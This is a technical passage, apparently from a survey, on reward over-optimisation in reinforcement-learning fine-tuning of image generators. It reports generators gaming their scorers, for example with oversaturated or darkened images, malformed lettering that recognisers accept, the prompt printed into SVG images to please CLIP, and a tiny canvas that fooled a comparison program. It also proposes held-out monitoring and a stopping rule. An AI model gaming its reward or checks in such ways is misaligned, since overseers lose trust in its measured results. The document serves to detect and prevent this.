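Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B in four separate runs, each with a different reward: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the fine-tuned judge ORM, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Janus-Pro-1B is a small model that builds an image token by token, as a language model writes text, so these runs had no denoising steps. Each run covered the training prompts three times in about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight existing scores throughout.

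Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The images had vivid backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours, and they showed the requested objects less accurately. The scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the paper's charts for this run stop there. HPS is based on people's votes between images, which don't record whether a voter chose an image for its overall quality or only for its brightness.

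Training on the detector or on ORM had the opposite effect. The score used as the reward rose steadily, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of technical image quality) fell. The generator made simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle and little around them. An isolated object is easy to recognise, and neither scorer rewards a believable setting.

The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

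Every run produced images with what Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and, in one image, a human body with a bear's head. They consider these artifacts the common failure of current rewards. Their test on pairs of clean and damaged images is consistent with this, since HPS did little better than chance and the detector mostly scored the two images in a pair equally.

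The study shows more clearly that training leaves such faults in place than that it causes them. The researchers' own artifact score stayed roughly flat under all four rewards, which means that training didn't remove the faults. A falling score would have suggested that it added more. The paper's main set of examples includes only trained models, so readers can't see how often Janus-Pro made the same mistakes before training.

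Results on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images, also complicate the picture. Hong and colleagues repeated the study with the larger Janus-Pro-7B. These are the grades for realism and aesthetics, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.5 | 37.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
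| HPS | 45.2 | 61.2 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| Detector | 41.0 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| ORM | 47.5 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| HPS and detector | 48.1 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 67.6 |

All four rewards made the small model's images more realistic, according to GPT-4o. On the larger model, HPS and the detector each lowered realism when used alone, although HPS raised the aesthetics grade by ten points. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that even a poor reward helps it overall. A better base model has less room for real improvement, so the damage is easier to see.

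### Pale backgrounds under a GenEval reward

Zhang and Liu compared two public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval using Flow-GRPO, one with the KL penalty and one without. Both score 0.94 on the benchmark. Every image from the version trained without the penalty has the same pale background, and different seeds give nearly identical compositions.

The version without the penalty also makes errors on different prompts. It gets "a white sandwich" right only 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the base model and 84% for the version with the penalty. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty and on one with it. For "a brown orange", the version without the penalty draws a dried slice of orange, which the detector accepts 97% of the time. A person might accept it too, or might consider it a loophole.

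Plain layouts also appear in the version with the penalty. For "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 such images but never in the requested arrangement. The trained model draws the dog and the tie apart, on a plain background, and repeats almost the same layout for every seed. This layout follows the prompt literally and is also the easiest one for a program that compares the centres of two boxes.

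The training reward also favours bare scenes because it penalises surplus objects for every prompt, while the benchmark penalises them only for counting prompts. If the prompt asks for one chair and the detector finds two, the credit for the chair falls from 1 to 0. A café with a second chair in the background therefore scores worse than a single chair in front of a blank wall. Zhang and Liu found surplus objects in 13% of the base model's images and in fewer than 3% of each trained model's. Some of this drop is better obedience to the prompt, but the rule also discourages backgrounds containing anything the detector could mistake for another copy of the requested object.

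### Dark images under UnifiedReward

In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments by Wang and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev's images got darker as their UnifiedReward ratings rose. Photographs have no single correct brightness to check the ratings against.

The other scores gave no warning. These are the results for the base model and for the versions trained on UnifiedReward and on HPSv2:

| Score | Base model | Trained on UnifiedReward | Trained on HPSv2 |
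|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.88 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.31 | 6.20 |
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.3 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| UniGenBench, requested style | 83.9 | 86.1 | 75.2 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.6 | 72.3 | 62.8 |

The model trained on UnifiedReward improved on every score in the table, including the one for matching a requested style, so someone who read only the table would conclude that training had gone well. The model may have improved in those respects, since a dark picture can still contain the right number of cups. Measuring average pixel brightness, which is easy to compute, would probably have revealed the drift toward darker images.

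The model trained against HPSv2 oversaturated its images and became much worse at producing the style the prompt requested, though the three scores that measure appeal did not reflect the oversaturation. The decline in style would be expected if the model applied the same strong colours to everything, because a pencil sketch or a faded photograph needs weak ones.

The illusory-advantage explanation covers why small differences in score have a large effect, but not why the images became darker instead of lighter. UnifiedReward might score images higher for being dark, or for something that comes with darkness, such as flaws that are harder to see. To help separate these possibilities, someone could darken a set of base-model images in small steps and score each version. If the score rises with every step, UnifiedReward rewards either darkness itself or the hiding of flaws, and repeating the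 test on flawless photographs would show which.

### Lettering that satisfies a recogniser

A text recogniser is built to read badly formed letters. If the middle bar is missing from the last letter of "COFFEE", a good recogniser still returns "COFFEE", because that is the likely word. This is useful for reading street signs, but when the recogniser's output is used as a reward, an image with a malformed letter gets full marks.

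*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors, both of which can inflate the OCR reward. Recognisers and vision-language models often read a malformed letter as the correct one, and they often skip text that is badly blurred or distorted. Skipping part of the requested word lowers the reward, but skipping a surplus word can raise it. For example, "COFFEF SHOP" scores 0.17, while "COFFEF" with an illegible smear beside it scores 0.83. Whenever the main word has a mistake, the reward is therefore higher if any extra lettering is unreadable.

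Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could mark malformed characters when asked. A model succeeded on an image if its count of bad characters was within about 30 to 40% of the true count. On English images with malformed characters, GPT-5 succeeded 15.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B 1.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B's result matters most for training, because verl-omni's guide uses that model to read text for its OCR reward. After fine-tuning on 1.4 million samples labelled for malformed characters, it succeeded 96.9% of the time, so a model can learn the task. Conventional recognisers scored zero, but they only output strings and cannot report a bad letter, as *TextAlign* (2026) also points out.

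Training on an OCR reward seems to leave malformed letters behind more than it creates them. Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on an ordinary OCR reward and used their fine-tuned model to count malformed characters. The share fell from 33% to 6% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 33% to 2% in FLUX.1-dev. Badly malformed letters confuse a recogniser, so training removes them, but the reward gives no incentive to fix the rest once the recogniser can guess the word. Training on a reward that penalises malformed letters lowered the shares further, to 4% and 1%. The fine-tuned model supplied this second reward as well as the counts, so the counts are biased in favour of the second result but not the first.

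Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, still drew wavy, distorted lines of small text after training on the OCR reward. In a long paragraph, even a low error rate leaves several words wrong.

A model can also have a high average text accuracy and still misspell many texts. The public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on the OCR reward reached 92% text accuracy in Liu and colleagues' test. Zhang and Liu ran it on 200 held-out prompts and found the exact text in only 64% of its images, compared with 19% for the base model. For texts of 17 characters or more, the figure was 51%. Partial credit probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 64%, because one wrong letter in a 17-letter text lowers the score by only 0.06.

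Repeated text is another likely result, because each extra copy gives the recogniser another chance to find a correct one. Zhu and colleagues changed the reward to match words in the image one to one with the requested words and penalise any left over, which they say are typically extraneous or repeated text. With the same recogniser, this raised FLUX.1-dev's accuracy score from 0.60 to 0.64 and left the shapes of the letters unchanged. Part of that gain may come from the matching also tolerating words in a different order, so the experiment doesn't show how common repetition was.

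The rest of the picture also gets worse. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 with versions of it trained with Flow-GRPO. The version trained on the OCR reward matched its prompts better than the base model but lost to it on aesthetics and image quality, which Mao and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on text. Raters found the version trained on PickScore more attractive but lower in image quality. The OCR reward measures only the text, so the street, the light and the people around a sign can deteriorate without lowering the score. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with their own improved text reward, and added PickScore and an aesthetic score to counter it.

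### Writing the answer into the picture

Generators can also produce lettering that nobody requested. In a 2023 experiment by Black and colleagues, a generator that could barely spell put a garbled number above the turtles.

The same trick reappeared in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), which trains a model to write SVG code, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes and text elements. When the reward used CLIP to measure similarity between the image and the prompt, the model learned to print the exact prompt, perfectly spelled, across the picture. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, and it rates a picture of words as highly similar to those words. The researchers solved the problem by deleting text elements before rendering the image.

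The model also learned to exploit a fault outside the scorer. In a task to reproduce a given image, the model's code set the canvas size, and the comparison program shrank the original to match before comparing the two. The model learned to set a tiny canvas, on which both pictures lost nearly all their detail and looked alike. Rendering at the original's size fixed this. Anyone who trains an image generator should therefore also check the code between the generator and the scorer, including any resizing or cropping.

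### What DPG-Bench questions would miss

A reward based on DPG-Bench's questions would miss the same errors the questions miss, such as unrequested objects and actions assigned to the wrong people. For a prompt with 21 nouns, it would also favour pictures that show every item clearly, which could lead to crowded scenes that resemble a catalogue page. Written labels could also raise the score if the answering model treats a word as evidence of the object. These are predictions from how the score works, not observed results.

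*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers trained generators with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need the probability of each denoising step. The reward was the share of questions about the prompt that a vision-language model considered satisfied. DPG-Bench works in a similar way but uses different prompts and questions. With one image per prompt, Qwen-Image's score on GenEval 2 fell from 31.8 to 27.4. With four, it rose to about 38, judging by the margin the paper reports.

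The fall with one image per prompt is probably a failure to learn, because the method relies on comparing several images generated from the same prompt. The gain with four suggests that a question-based reward can improve accuracy in a short run. The test provides little evidence about crowded scenes or odd lighting, because the benchmark has no questions about either.

### A critic's taste for sunsets

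The main experiment by Li and colleagues shows how quickly an unrequested trait can spread. It used no reward; the generator learned from a rewritten version of its own prompt, through a method called self-distillation.

In each round, the generator makes an image, and a vision-language model acts as a critic. If the prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the image has three, the critic writes a fuller prompt that stresses the number four. A copy of the generator, the teacher, receives the critic's prompt $r$, while the generator in training, the student, receives the user's original prompt $c$. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the same noisy image $x_\sigma$:

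$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_\sigma, \sigma, r) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the predicted direction from image to noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The student should learn to generate from the short prompt what the teacher generates from the better prompt.

However, the critic's prompts contain much more than the correction. A typical user prompt had 10 words, and its rewritten version had 22 to 25. Depending on the generator, 59 to 74% of the rewritten prompts added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned. In the monkey example, the critic added a mossy log and a golden sunset.

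To measure the effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to put warm sunset light in every rewritten prompt, but left its diagnosis of errors unchanged. The share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images showing a sunset rose from 2.2% at the start to more than 80% by the fifth round. One variant also pushed the student away from a description of the failed image and updated the teacher after every round. Its share reached 98% within two rounds, because each new teacher already tended to add sunsets. Critics biased towards cold light or vintage film had similar effects.

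The correction is small compared with the change in scenery. The original and rewritten prompts both specify four monkeys, so they differ mainly in the log and the light. Across 1,146 failed images, Li and colleagues found that only 5.7% of the change indicated by the teacher, measured as squared length, lay in the direction of the correction at the high noise levels where a picture's layout forms.

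They then removed the scenery from the training signal by filling in the critic's prompt twice, once with four monkeys and once with three, and training only on the difference between the teacher's two predictions. The log and the sunset are the same in both versions, so they largely cancel out. With the same sunset-biased critic, the share of sunsets stayed at 2.2%, so the rewritten scenery must have caused the spread.

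The 80% figure came from a critic with an extreme instruction, and an ordinary critic would have a weaker tendency. But training can amplify weak tendencies too. In one run with a critic that had no such instruction, only 4.5% of the rewritten prompts mentioned warm light, but 25.9% of the trained model's images showed a sunset.

The result applies to reward training only by analogy. In GRPO, a habit spreads because images with it score higher, while here the student copies it from the teacher. The visible symptom is the same, and an accuracy score can miss it in both cases. A score based on questions about monkeys doesn't fall when the image also has a sunset, and some of the FLUX.2 models became more accurate even as the critic's style spread to nearly every image. When an unrequested feature spreads, people should therefore check the training images and any prompts that a model has rewritten,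 as well as the reward.

### A checklist for inspecting images

The most useful tool for finding these faults is a grid of images made from a fixed set of prompts and random seeds. The base model generates the grid before training, and every saved version of the model generates it again with the same settings. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, any difference between two images in the same cell comes from training.

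A grid of 24 prompts with four seeds each has 96 images, which one person can view in a few minutes. If a fault affects 3% of images independently, the grid has about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Half the prompts should resemble the training prompts. The others should cover things the reward ignores, such as portraits, crowds, landscapes, a pencil sketch, a dim room and an overcast street. A few should be prompts that the base model already handles well.

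Step counts don't transfer between projects. Image quality under an HPS-type reward collapsed near step 160 in one study and after step 1,200 in another. It is safer to inspect a new grid after each sizeable rise in the reward. For each grid:

1. View all the images together at a small size. A shared colour cast, a general darkening or a repeated pale background is easiest to see this way. Plot average brightness and saturation against the base model's values.
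2. Cover the main objects and look at what remains. Check whether streets, rooms and landscapes still have the detail they had in the base model's images.
3. View hands, limbs, faces, wheels and tools at full resolution. Many scorers shrink the image first, so faults of this size have no effect on the reward.
4. Count the objects yourself, including partial ones and any that merge with their neighbours.
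5. Read requested text letter by letter, from the last letter to the first, so that you don't correct it as a recogniser would. Note how often the text appears and whether its size suits the object it is on.
6. Look for lettering in images whose prompts requested none.
7. List anything that appears in several images without being in their prompts, such as people, sunsets or film grain. Count how many of the base model's images have it too.
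8. Compare the four seeds of each prompt. If they share one layout and the base model's images didn't, measure the loss of variety.
9. Check the prompts that ask for a particular style, light or mood. A habit is most obvious where the prompt asks for its opposite.
10. Find every cell where the base model was right and the trained model is wrong. The average score can rise while such losses accumulate.
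11. Sort the images by reward and look at the highest-scoring ones for each prompt. If a person would have ranked them low, save them as test cases for the scorer.

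## Watching scores that were not trained on

The most common way to detect over-optimisation is to compute scores that the reward doesn't include and plot them beside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while these held-out scores fall, the generator has probably begun to exploit its scorer. A program can compute the scores for every saved version of the generator, whereas people can inspect a grid of images only a few times during training.

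The held-out scores should come from prompts unlike the training prompts, because damage often spreads beyond the trained task. A generator trained only on prompts that list a few objects may also become worse at portraits and landscapes.

### The Flow-GRPO runs with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. They measured each trained skill on its own test prompts and computed five other scores on DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts. The five were the aesthetic score, ImageReward, PickScore, UnifiedReward and DeQA, which rates low-level quality and penalises distortion and damaged texture.

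| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
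| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs ended with the same trained score, so the reward alone could not distinguish them. Without the penalty, all five held-out scores fell, and DeQA dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, DeQA was almost unchanged at 4.01, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03.

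PickScore fell from 22.34 to 21.16. By the formula for preference models, a gap of 1.18 points means that people would choose the base model's picture about 76% of the time. Reporting the fall as a 5% drop would hide how large that preference is.

Wang and colleagues, who developed GRPO-Guard, studied how this kind of damage arises by converting the model's current estimate of the finished image into a picture at each denoising step. At the noisiest steps, the over-optimised model's estimates contained little except the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. At the last steps, the model refined fine detail less well than the base model and left noise and artifacts, which DeQA is designed to measure.

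Training for text accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. Without the penalty, DeQA fell to 3.66 and ImageReward to 0.58. With the penalty, both stayed near or above their starting values, and text accuracy was one percentage point lower than without it.

The held-out scores did not reveal a problem in the PickScore runs. All five rose with or without the penalty, but without it, different seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. A score that rates one image at a time can't detect this similarity. Liu and colleagues also suspect that PickScore overlaps with the scores they used to check it. Like PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward were trained on human judgements, and one of the five held-out scores is PickScore itself on different prompts.

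### Checking that the gain is real

Held-out tests can also show that training has taught the model a skill rather than a way to exploit the reward. The table breaks down Liu and colleagues' results on 20 object classes left out of training and compares them with their main model's results on classes seen in training.

| Skill | Familiar classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 → 0.99 | 0.26 → 0.84 |
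| Counting | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.86 |
| Two objects with a colour each | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.77 |
| Two objects | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.94 |

For each skill, the gain on new classes was at least 70% of the gain on classes seen in training, so the model can't have learned only how to draw particular pairs of objects for the detector.

Counting carried over less well to larger numbers. On prompts with five or six objects, accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so the model still failed more than half of them. The counting score of 0.95 does not reflect these failures.

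Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++ without further training. This broader benchmark of composition uses objects and relations that differ substantially from GenEval's.

| Skill | Base model | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
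| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The texture score fell by 0.010, which is probably too little to matter. Li and colleagues, who ran the sunset-critic experiments, tested the same base model on the same benchmark with slightly different generation settings. They got a texture score 0.006 lower than Liu and colleagues did, and a score for position in the picture plane 0.019 higher. The trained model's position score rose by 0.260, which is far more than either of these differences.

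The two groups also got different GenEval scores for this base model, 0.63 and 0.67. Comparing a trained model with a published baseline could therefore show a gain of 0.04 that did not come from training. It is safer to rescore the base model with the same code, settings and number of images used for the trained model.

Better object placement is the most convincing gain, because Bhatnagar's human labels also showed it. However, T2I-CompBench++ uses an object detector to score position, and Bhatnagar found that even a detector not used in training favoured the trained model's images. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from objects being easier to detect.

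### When held-out scores disagree

The Flow-GRPO results for GenEval are unusually clear, because every held-out score fell in the run without the penalty. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, trained two generators that make an image in about five steps, and got mixed results on the same five scores. These are three of the runs:

| Score | MeanFlow, trained on GenEval | sCM, trained on GenEval | sCM, trained on text |
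|---|---|---|---|
| Trained score | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.80 | 0.49 → 0.89 |
| Aesthetic | 5.54 → 5.39 | 5.47 → 5.24 | 5.47 → 5.40 |
| DeQA | 4.17 → 3.21 | 3.75 → 3.89 | 3.75 → 3.78 |
| ImageReward | 0.39 → 0.64 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.35 |
| PickScore | 21.63 → 21.82 | 21.50 → 22.10 | 21.50 → 21.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.72 → 2.87 | 2.67 → 3.08 | 2.67 → 2.71 |

GenEval training raised MeanFlow's ImageReward score but sharply lowered its DeQA score. The training improves how well pictures match their prompts, but it may also have reduced fine detail. ImageReward depends partly on prompt matching, so the gain there can hide a loss of detail, whereas DeQA rates the picture without regard to the prompt.

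When sCM was trained on text, DeQA did not reveal the problem, but ImageReward fell. No single score would have detected the problem in every run, so a monitor needs separate scores for technical quality, visual appeal and how well images match the prompt.

*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks generators separately on technical quality, aesthetics and how well they match the prompt. Among the twelve tested, Z-Image-Turbo came first for technical quality and last for aesthetics. SDXL came second for aesthetics and last for matching the prompt. An average would have placed both near the middle and hidden each one's weakness.

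### Composite "gold" scores

Some researchers combine several held-out scores into one and call it a gold score. The term comes from work on language models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who used a large reward model in place of people. That model also labelled the training data for the smaller proxy rewards, so it was the true objective by construction.

GRPO-Guard's gold score combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and Wang and colleagues compute it on the PickScore validation prompts. While training on GenEval or text-recognition scores, they also track PickScore as a substitute for the gold score. "Gold" means only that training didn't use the score. None of these models defines what people want from a picture, so a generator can still lose quality in ways that all three gold-score models miss.

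The choice of scoring models not used in training matters most when they are similar to the reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore raised the composite score by 16 to 20%. People may well have liked those images more, but the composite uses three models of human preference, and any bias they share with PickScore would probably raise their scores too.

The human comparisons in GRPO-Guard support the composite's ranking of the corrected and uncorrected methods. But they don't include the base model, so they can't confirm how much quality either method lost.

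Averaging the scores can also hide a decline in one of them. When scores have different ranges, a common method is to divide each by the base model's score and average the ratios. In the MeanFlow run on GenEval, the ratios are 1.64 for ImageReward, 1.06 for UnifiedReward and 0.77 for DeQA. Their average is 1.16, which looks like a 16% gain even though the model lost almost a quarter of its DeQA score. ImageReward dominates the average because its zero point is arbitrary and the base model happened to score close to it.

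A better composite divides the change in each score by how much that score normally varies between the base model's images. It should also appear beside its components, because the component with the largest drop usually shows what went wrong.

### Judges from a second model family

A vision-language judge may share errors with the model that supplied the reward, especially if the same company built both. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as the critic in their work on self-distillation, and GenEval 2's standard judge is the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. They therefore had InternVL3.5-38B, from another developer, answer the same questions about the same images.

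The main test used Hindsight Twins, the paper's method for cancelling out the critic's scenery. On Qwen-Image, the Qwen judge's score rose from 31.8 to 49.0 and the InternVL judge's from 48.8 to 62.8. The InternVL judge gives much higher scores overall, but the gains of 17 and 14 points are similar. If the generator had mainly learned to exploit the Qwen judge's errors, the InternVL gain should have been much smaller.

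Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than it appears. InternVL3.5-38B has its own image encoder but uses a Qwen3 language model, so both judges may make the same error in processing a question even when they process the image differently.

A rival method in the same study shows what can happen when a very different scorer joins the comparison. This method kept the critic's added scenery in its training signal. The table shows its results on FLUX.2-klein, a small version of FLUX.2. For the GenEval 2 scores, the researchers used a running average of the model's weights over the course of training:

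| Scorer | Base model | After 6 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2, Qwen judge | 23.5 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| GenEval 2, InternVL judge | 40.9 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| GenEval, object detector | 76.4 | 79.6 | 72.6 |

Both judges scored the final model well above the base model, while the detector scored it below. The judges could have missed real errors, or the extra scenery could have caused false errors in an old detector that is already less reliable on newer images. The two benchmarks also use different prompts. Only human labels could settle which is right, so a disagreement like this is a good reason to collect some.

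Judges can also monitor side effects that the main score does not measure. Li and colleagues had InternVL answer four yes-or-no questions about every test image, such as whether warm sunset light fills the scene and whether the background is plain. To check its answers, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions about 12,000 images. The two models' answers correlated at 0.98 for sunset light and 0.92 for plain backgrounds.

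These questions showed that the researchers' own method increased the share of images with plain backgrounds, from 62% for the base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 76% after six rounds and 83% after nine. Li and colleagues treat plain backgrounds as a sign that training has not introduced the critic's scenery. But the increase is also a departure from the base model, and GenEval training with no KL penalty produced the same drift towards empty backgrounds. A monitor should therefore flag both increases and decreases in plain backgrounds.

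### Fresh prompts

New prompts test whether a gain depends on the particular prompts that developers trained or tuned on. DynT2I-Eval produces new prompts automatically by breaking 14,845 long image descriptions into parts, such as subject, lighting and camera position, and recombining them. About a trillion combinations are possible, so developers can't memorise them all.

Wang and colleagues used this generator to make four sets of 500 prompts, A to D. They tried 26 generation settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, picked the best on set A, and measured how much of its advantage survived on the other sets:

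$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain over the default settings on a new set}}{\text{gain over the default settings on set A}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the whole gain carried over. With VQAScore as the scorer, the ratios were −0.11, 0.14 and 0.14. The settings that ranked first on set A ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the new sets. The ratios for the average of the five best settings were somewhat higher, between 0.12 and 0.37.

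This experiment used no reinforcement learning, so its ratios don't predict how much of a training gain would survive. It does show that 500 prompts are few enough to mislead people even when they are only choosing between settings. Some of the loss is due to chance, since the best of 26 noisy results is likely to have scored well partly by luck.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image on GenEval 2's own 800 prompts and, separately, on 800 new prompts built from the same kinds of object, number and relation. They tested both versions on the benchmark's prompts, where the base model scores 31.8.

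| Method, with one image per prompt | Trained on the test prompts | Trained on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| Rival method with the critic's scenery | 44.5 | 44.4 |
| Hindsight Twins | 48.8 | 49.0 |

DiffusionNFT, the only method in the table that trains on a reward, appears to improve results slightly on the test prompts and worsen them on new ones. But repeated runs on the test prompts varied by about 4.5 points, so chance may explain part of the gap. DiffusionNFT's score of about 38 with four images per prompt also came from training on the test prompts. The fair comparison is with 32.7, so the extra images added about five points.

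Fresh prompts don't correct errors in the scorer. If a judge accepts giraffes without bodies, it will probably accept zebras without bodies too. DynT2I-Eval checked its automatic verdicts against 450 human comparisons of image pairs. The two agreed in 81% of cases, with ties counted as a separate answer. Agreement was 85% on how well images matched the prompt and 76% on aesthetics.

### How held-out scores lose their value

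Several held-out scores may give little more information than one if the models behind them learned from similar data. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. In Hong and colleagues' test on clean and damaged images, HPS did about as well as chance and the aesthetic score did worse. Both scores could stay level while the generator draws more and more extra limbs.

Labelled images can show whether two scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4%. If both are instead wrong on 15%, the second scorer adds little protection.

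Human comparisons are another reason to be cautious about the Flow-GRPO table. DeQA stayed level after text training with the KL penalty and rose after PickScore training, but Mao and colleagues found that people rated both kinds of trained model lower than the base model for image quality. The two groups may have tested different trained versions, but a steady DeQA score doesn't guarantee that people will see no loss of quality.

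A held-out score also becomes less reliable when people use it to choose a model. If ten saved versions are equally good and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the highest score will be about 2 points above the true value on average. Choosing that version does no harm, but reporting its score exaggerates its quality. With more versions to choose from, people are also more likely to pick one that exploits the held-out scorer's errors. The final score should therefore come from prompts, and if possible a scorer, that were not used to choose the model.

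The 1.3-point figure in this example comes from measurements by Li and colleagues. They scored the same saved models twice with the same random seed but different batch sizes and slightly different numerical precision, which was enough to change the images. With one image for each of 400 prompts, the standard deviation of a single GenEval 2 score was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt reduced these standard deviations to 0.6 and 1.2.

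Variation between training runs can be much larger. After six rounds of the rival method on FLUX.2-klein, the latest weights had a mean GenEval 2 score of 22.4, with a standard deviation of 6.3 between runs. The base model scored 23.5. The running average of the weights did better, at 27.3, but still had a standard deviation of 3.7. A single run could easily have suggested a clear success or failure. The text-to-image results in *Flow-Map GRPO* come from one training seed each, and Liu and colleagues give one figure per setting without a range. The fall of 1.30 in DeQA is probably too large to be due to chance, but differences such as 3.51 against 3.33 in UnifiedReward could change in a second run.

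### A monitoring schedule and a stopping rule

The following schedule is a proposal based on these results, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Before training starts:

1. Choose at least one held-out score for each of prompt match, technical quality and appeal. The judge for prompt match should come from a different model family than the reward.
2. Add some simple measurements of side effects, such as brightness, saturation and the share of plain backgrounds, plus a measure of variety between seeds.
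3. Prepare a monitoring set of about 200 prompts, half of them unlike the training prompts. Prepare a second set of about 500 and leave it unused until the end.
4. Score the base model twice on the monitoring set with different seeds, to see how much each score varies by chance.
5. Write down the largest fall in each score that would be acceptable. In the GenEval run with the KL penalty, the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 while three other scores rose, and some people would accept that trade.

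Checks during training are better spaced by reward than by step count, with one each time the reward covers another tenth of the expected gain. For a run meant to raise GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95, that is a check at every rise of about 0.03. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses high-scoring images from earlier in training and matches Flow-GRPO's final results in about 34% of the steps. Checking every 500 steps would therefore give it about a third as many checks as Flow-GRPO over the same rise in reward.

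The schedule also needs a maximum gap between checks, such as a twentieth of the planned steps. The reward may hardly move near the top of its range while the images keep changing.

The stopping rule compares the current model with an earlier version on the same prompts. For each prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the current model's held-out score minus the earlier version's score, averaged over the images for that prompt. With $n$ prompts, the mean difference $\bar d$ has a standard error of

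$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pause training if the reward has held steady or risen, and $\bar d$ is below $-2\,\text{SE}$ for the same score at two checks in a row. Then generate new images from both versions with new seeds and score them again. If the fall persists and exceeds the limit set in advance, stop and go back to the last version before the decline.

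If the differences in DeQA have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error with 200 prompts is about 0.035, so the rule can detect a fall of 0.07. That is about a twentieth of the fall in the GenEval run without the KL penalty.

The repeat measurement is necessary because five scores checked ten times give 50 comparisons, and about one of them would cross the threshold by chance. If the earlier version was picked because it scored best so far, its high score may also be partly luck, and measuring it again with new seeds removes that advantage.

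A drop in a held-out score from its peak is a warning that over-optimisation has begun, even if the model is still better than the base model. If the score falls below the base model's, training has made the model worse by that measure, so both comparisons are worth plotting. If the reward and the held-out scores collapse together, the likely cause is unstable training.

Stopping early limits the damage but gives up any further real improvement. Liu and colleagues found that training with a suitable KL penalty preserved image quality and reached the same high reward as training without one, though it took longer. An early warning in a run without a penalty is therefore a good reason to restart with one.

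After choosing a version, a team should score it and the base model once on the unused prompts, with at least four images per prompt. If the budget allows, the team should also repeat the whole training run with two more seeds and report the range. If the new scores contradict the ones that guided the choice, people should compare the images before the team releases the model.

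## Measuring loss of variety and drift from the base model

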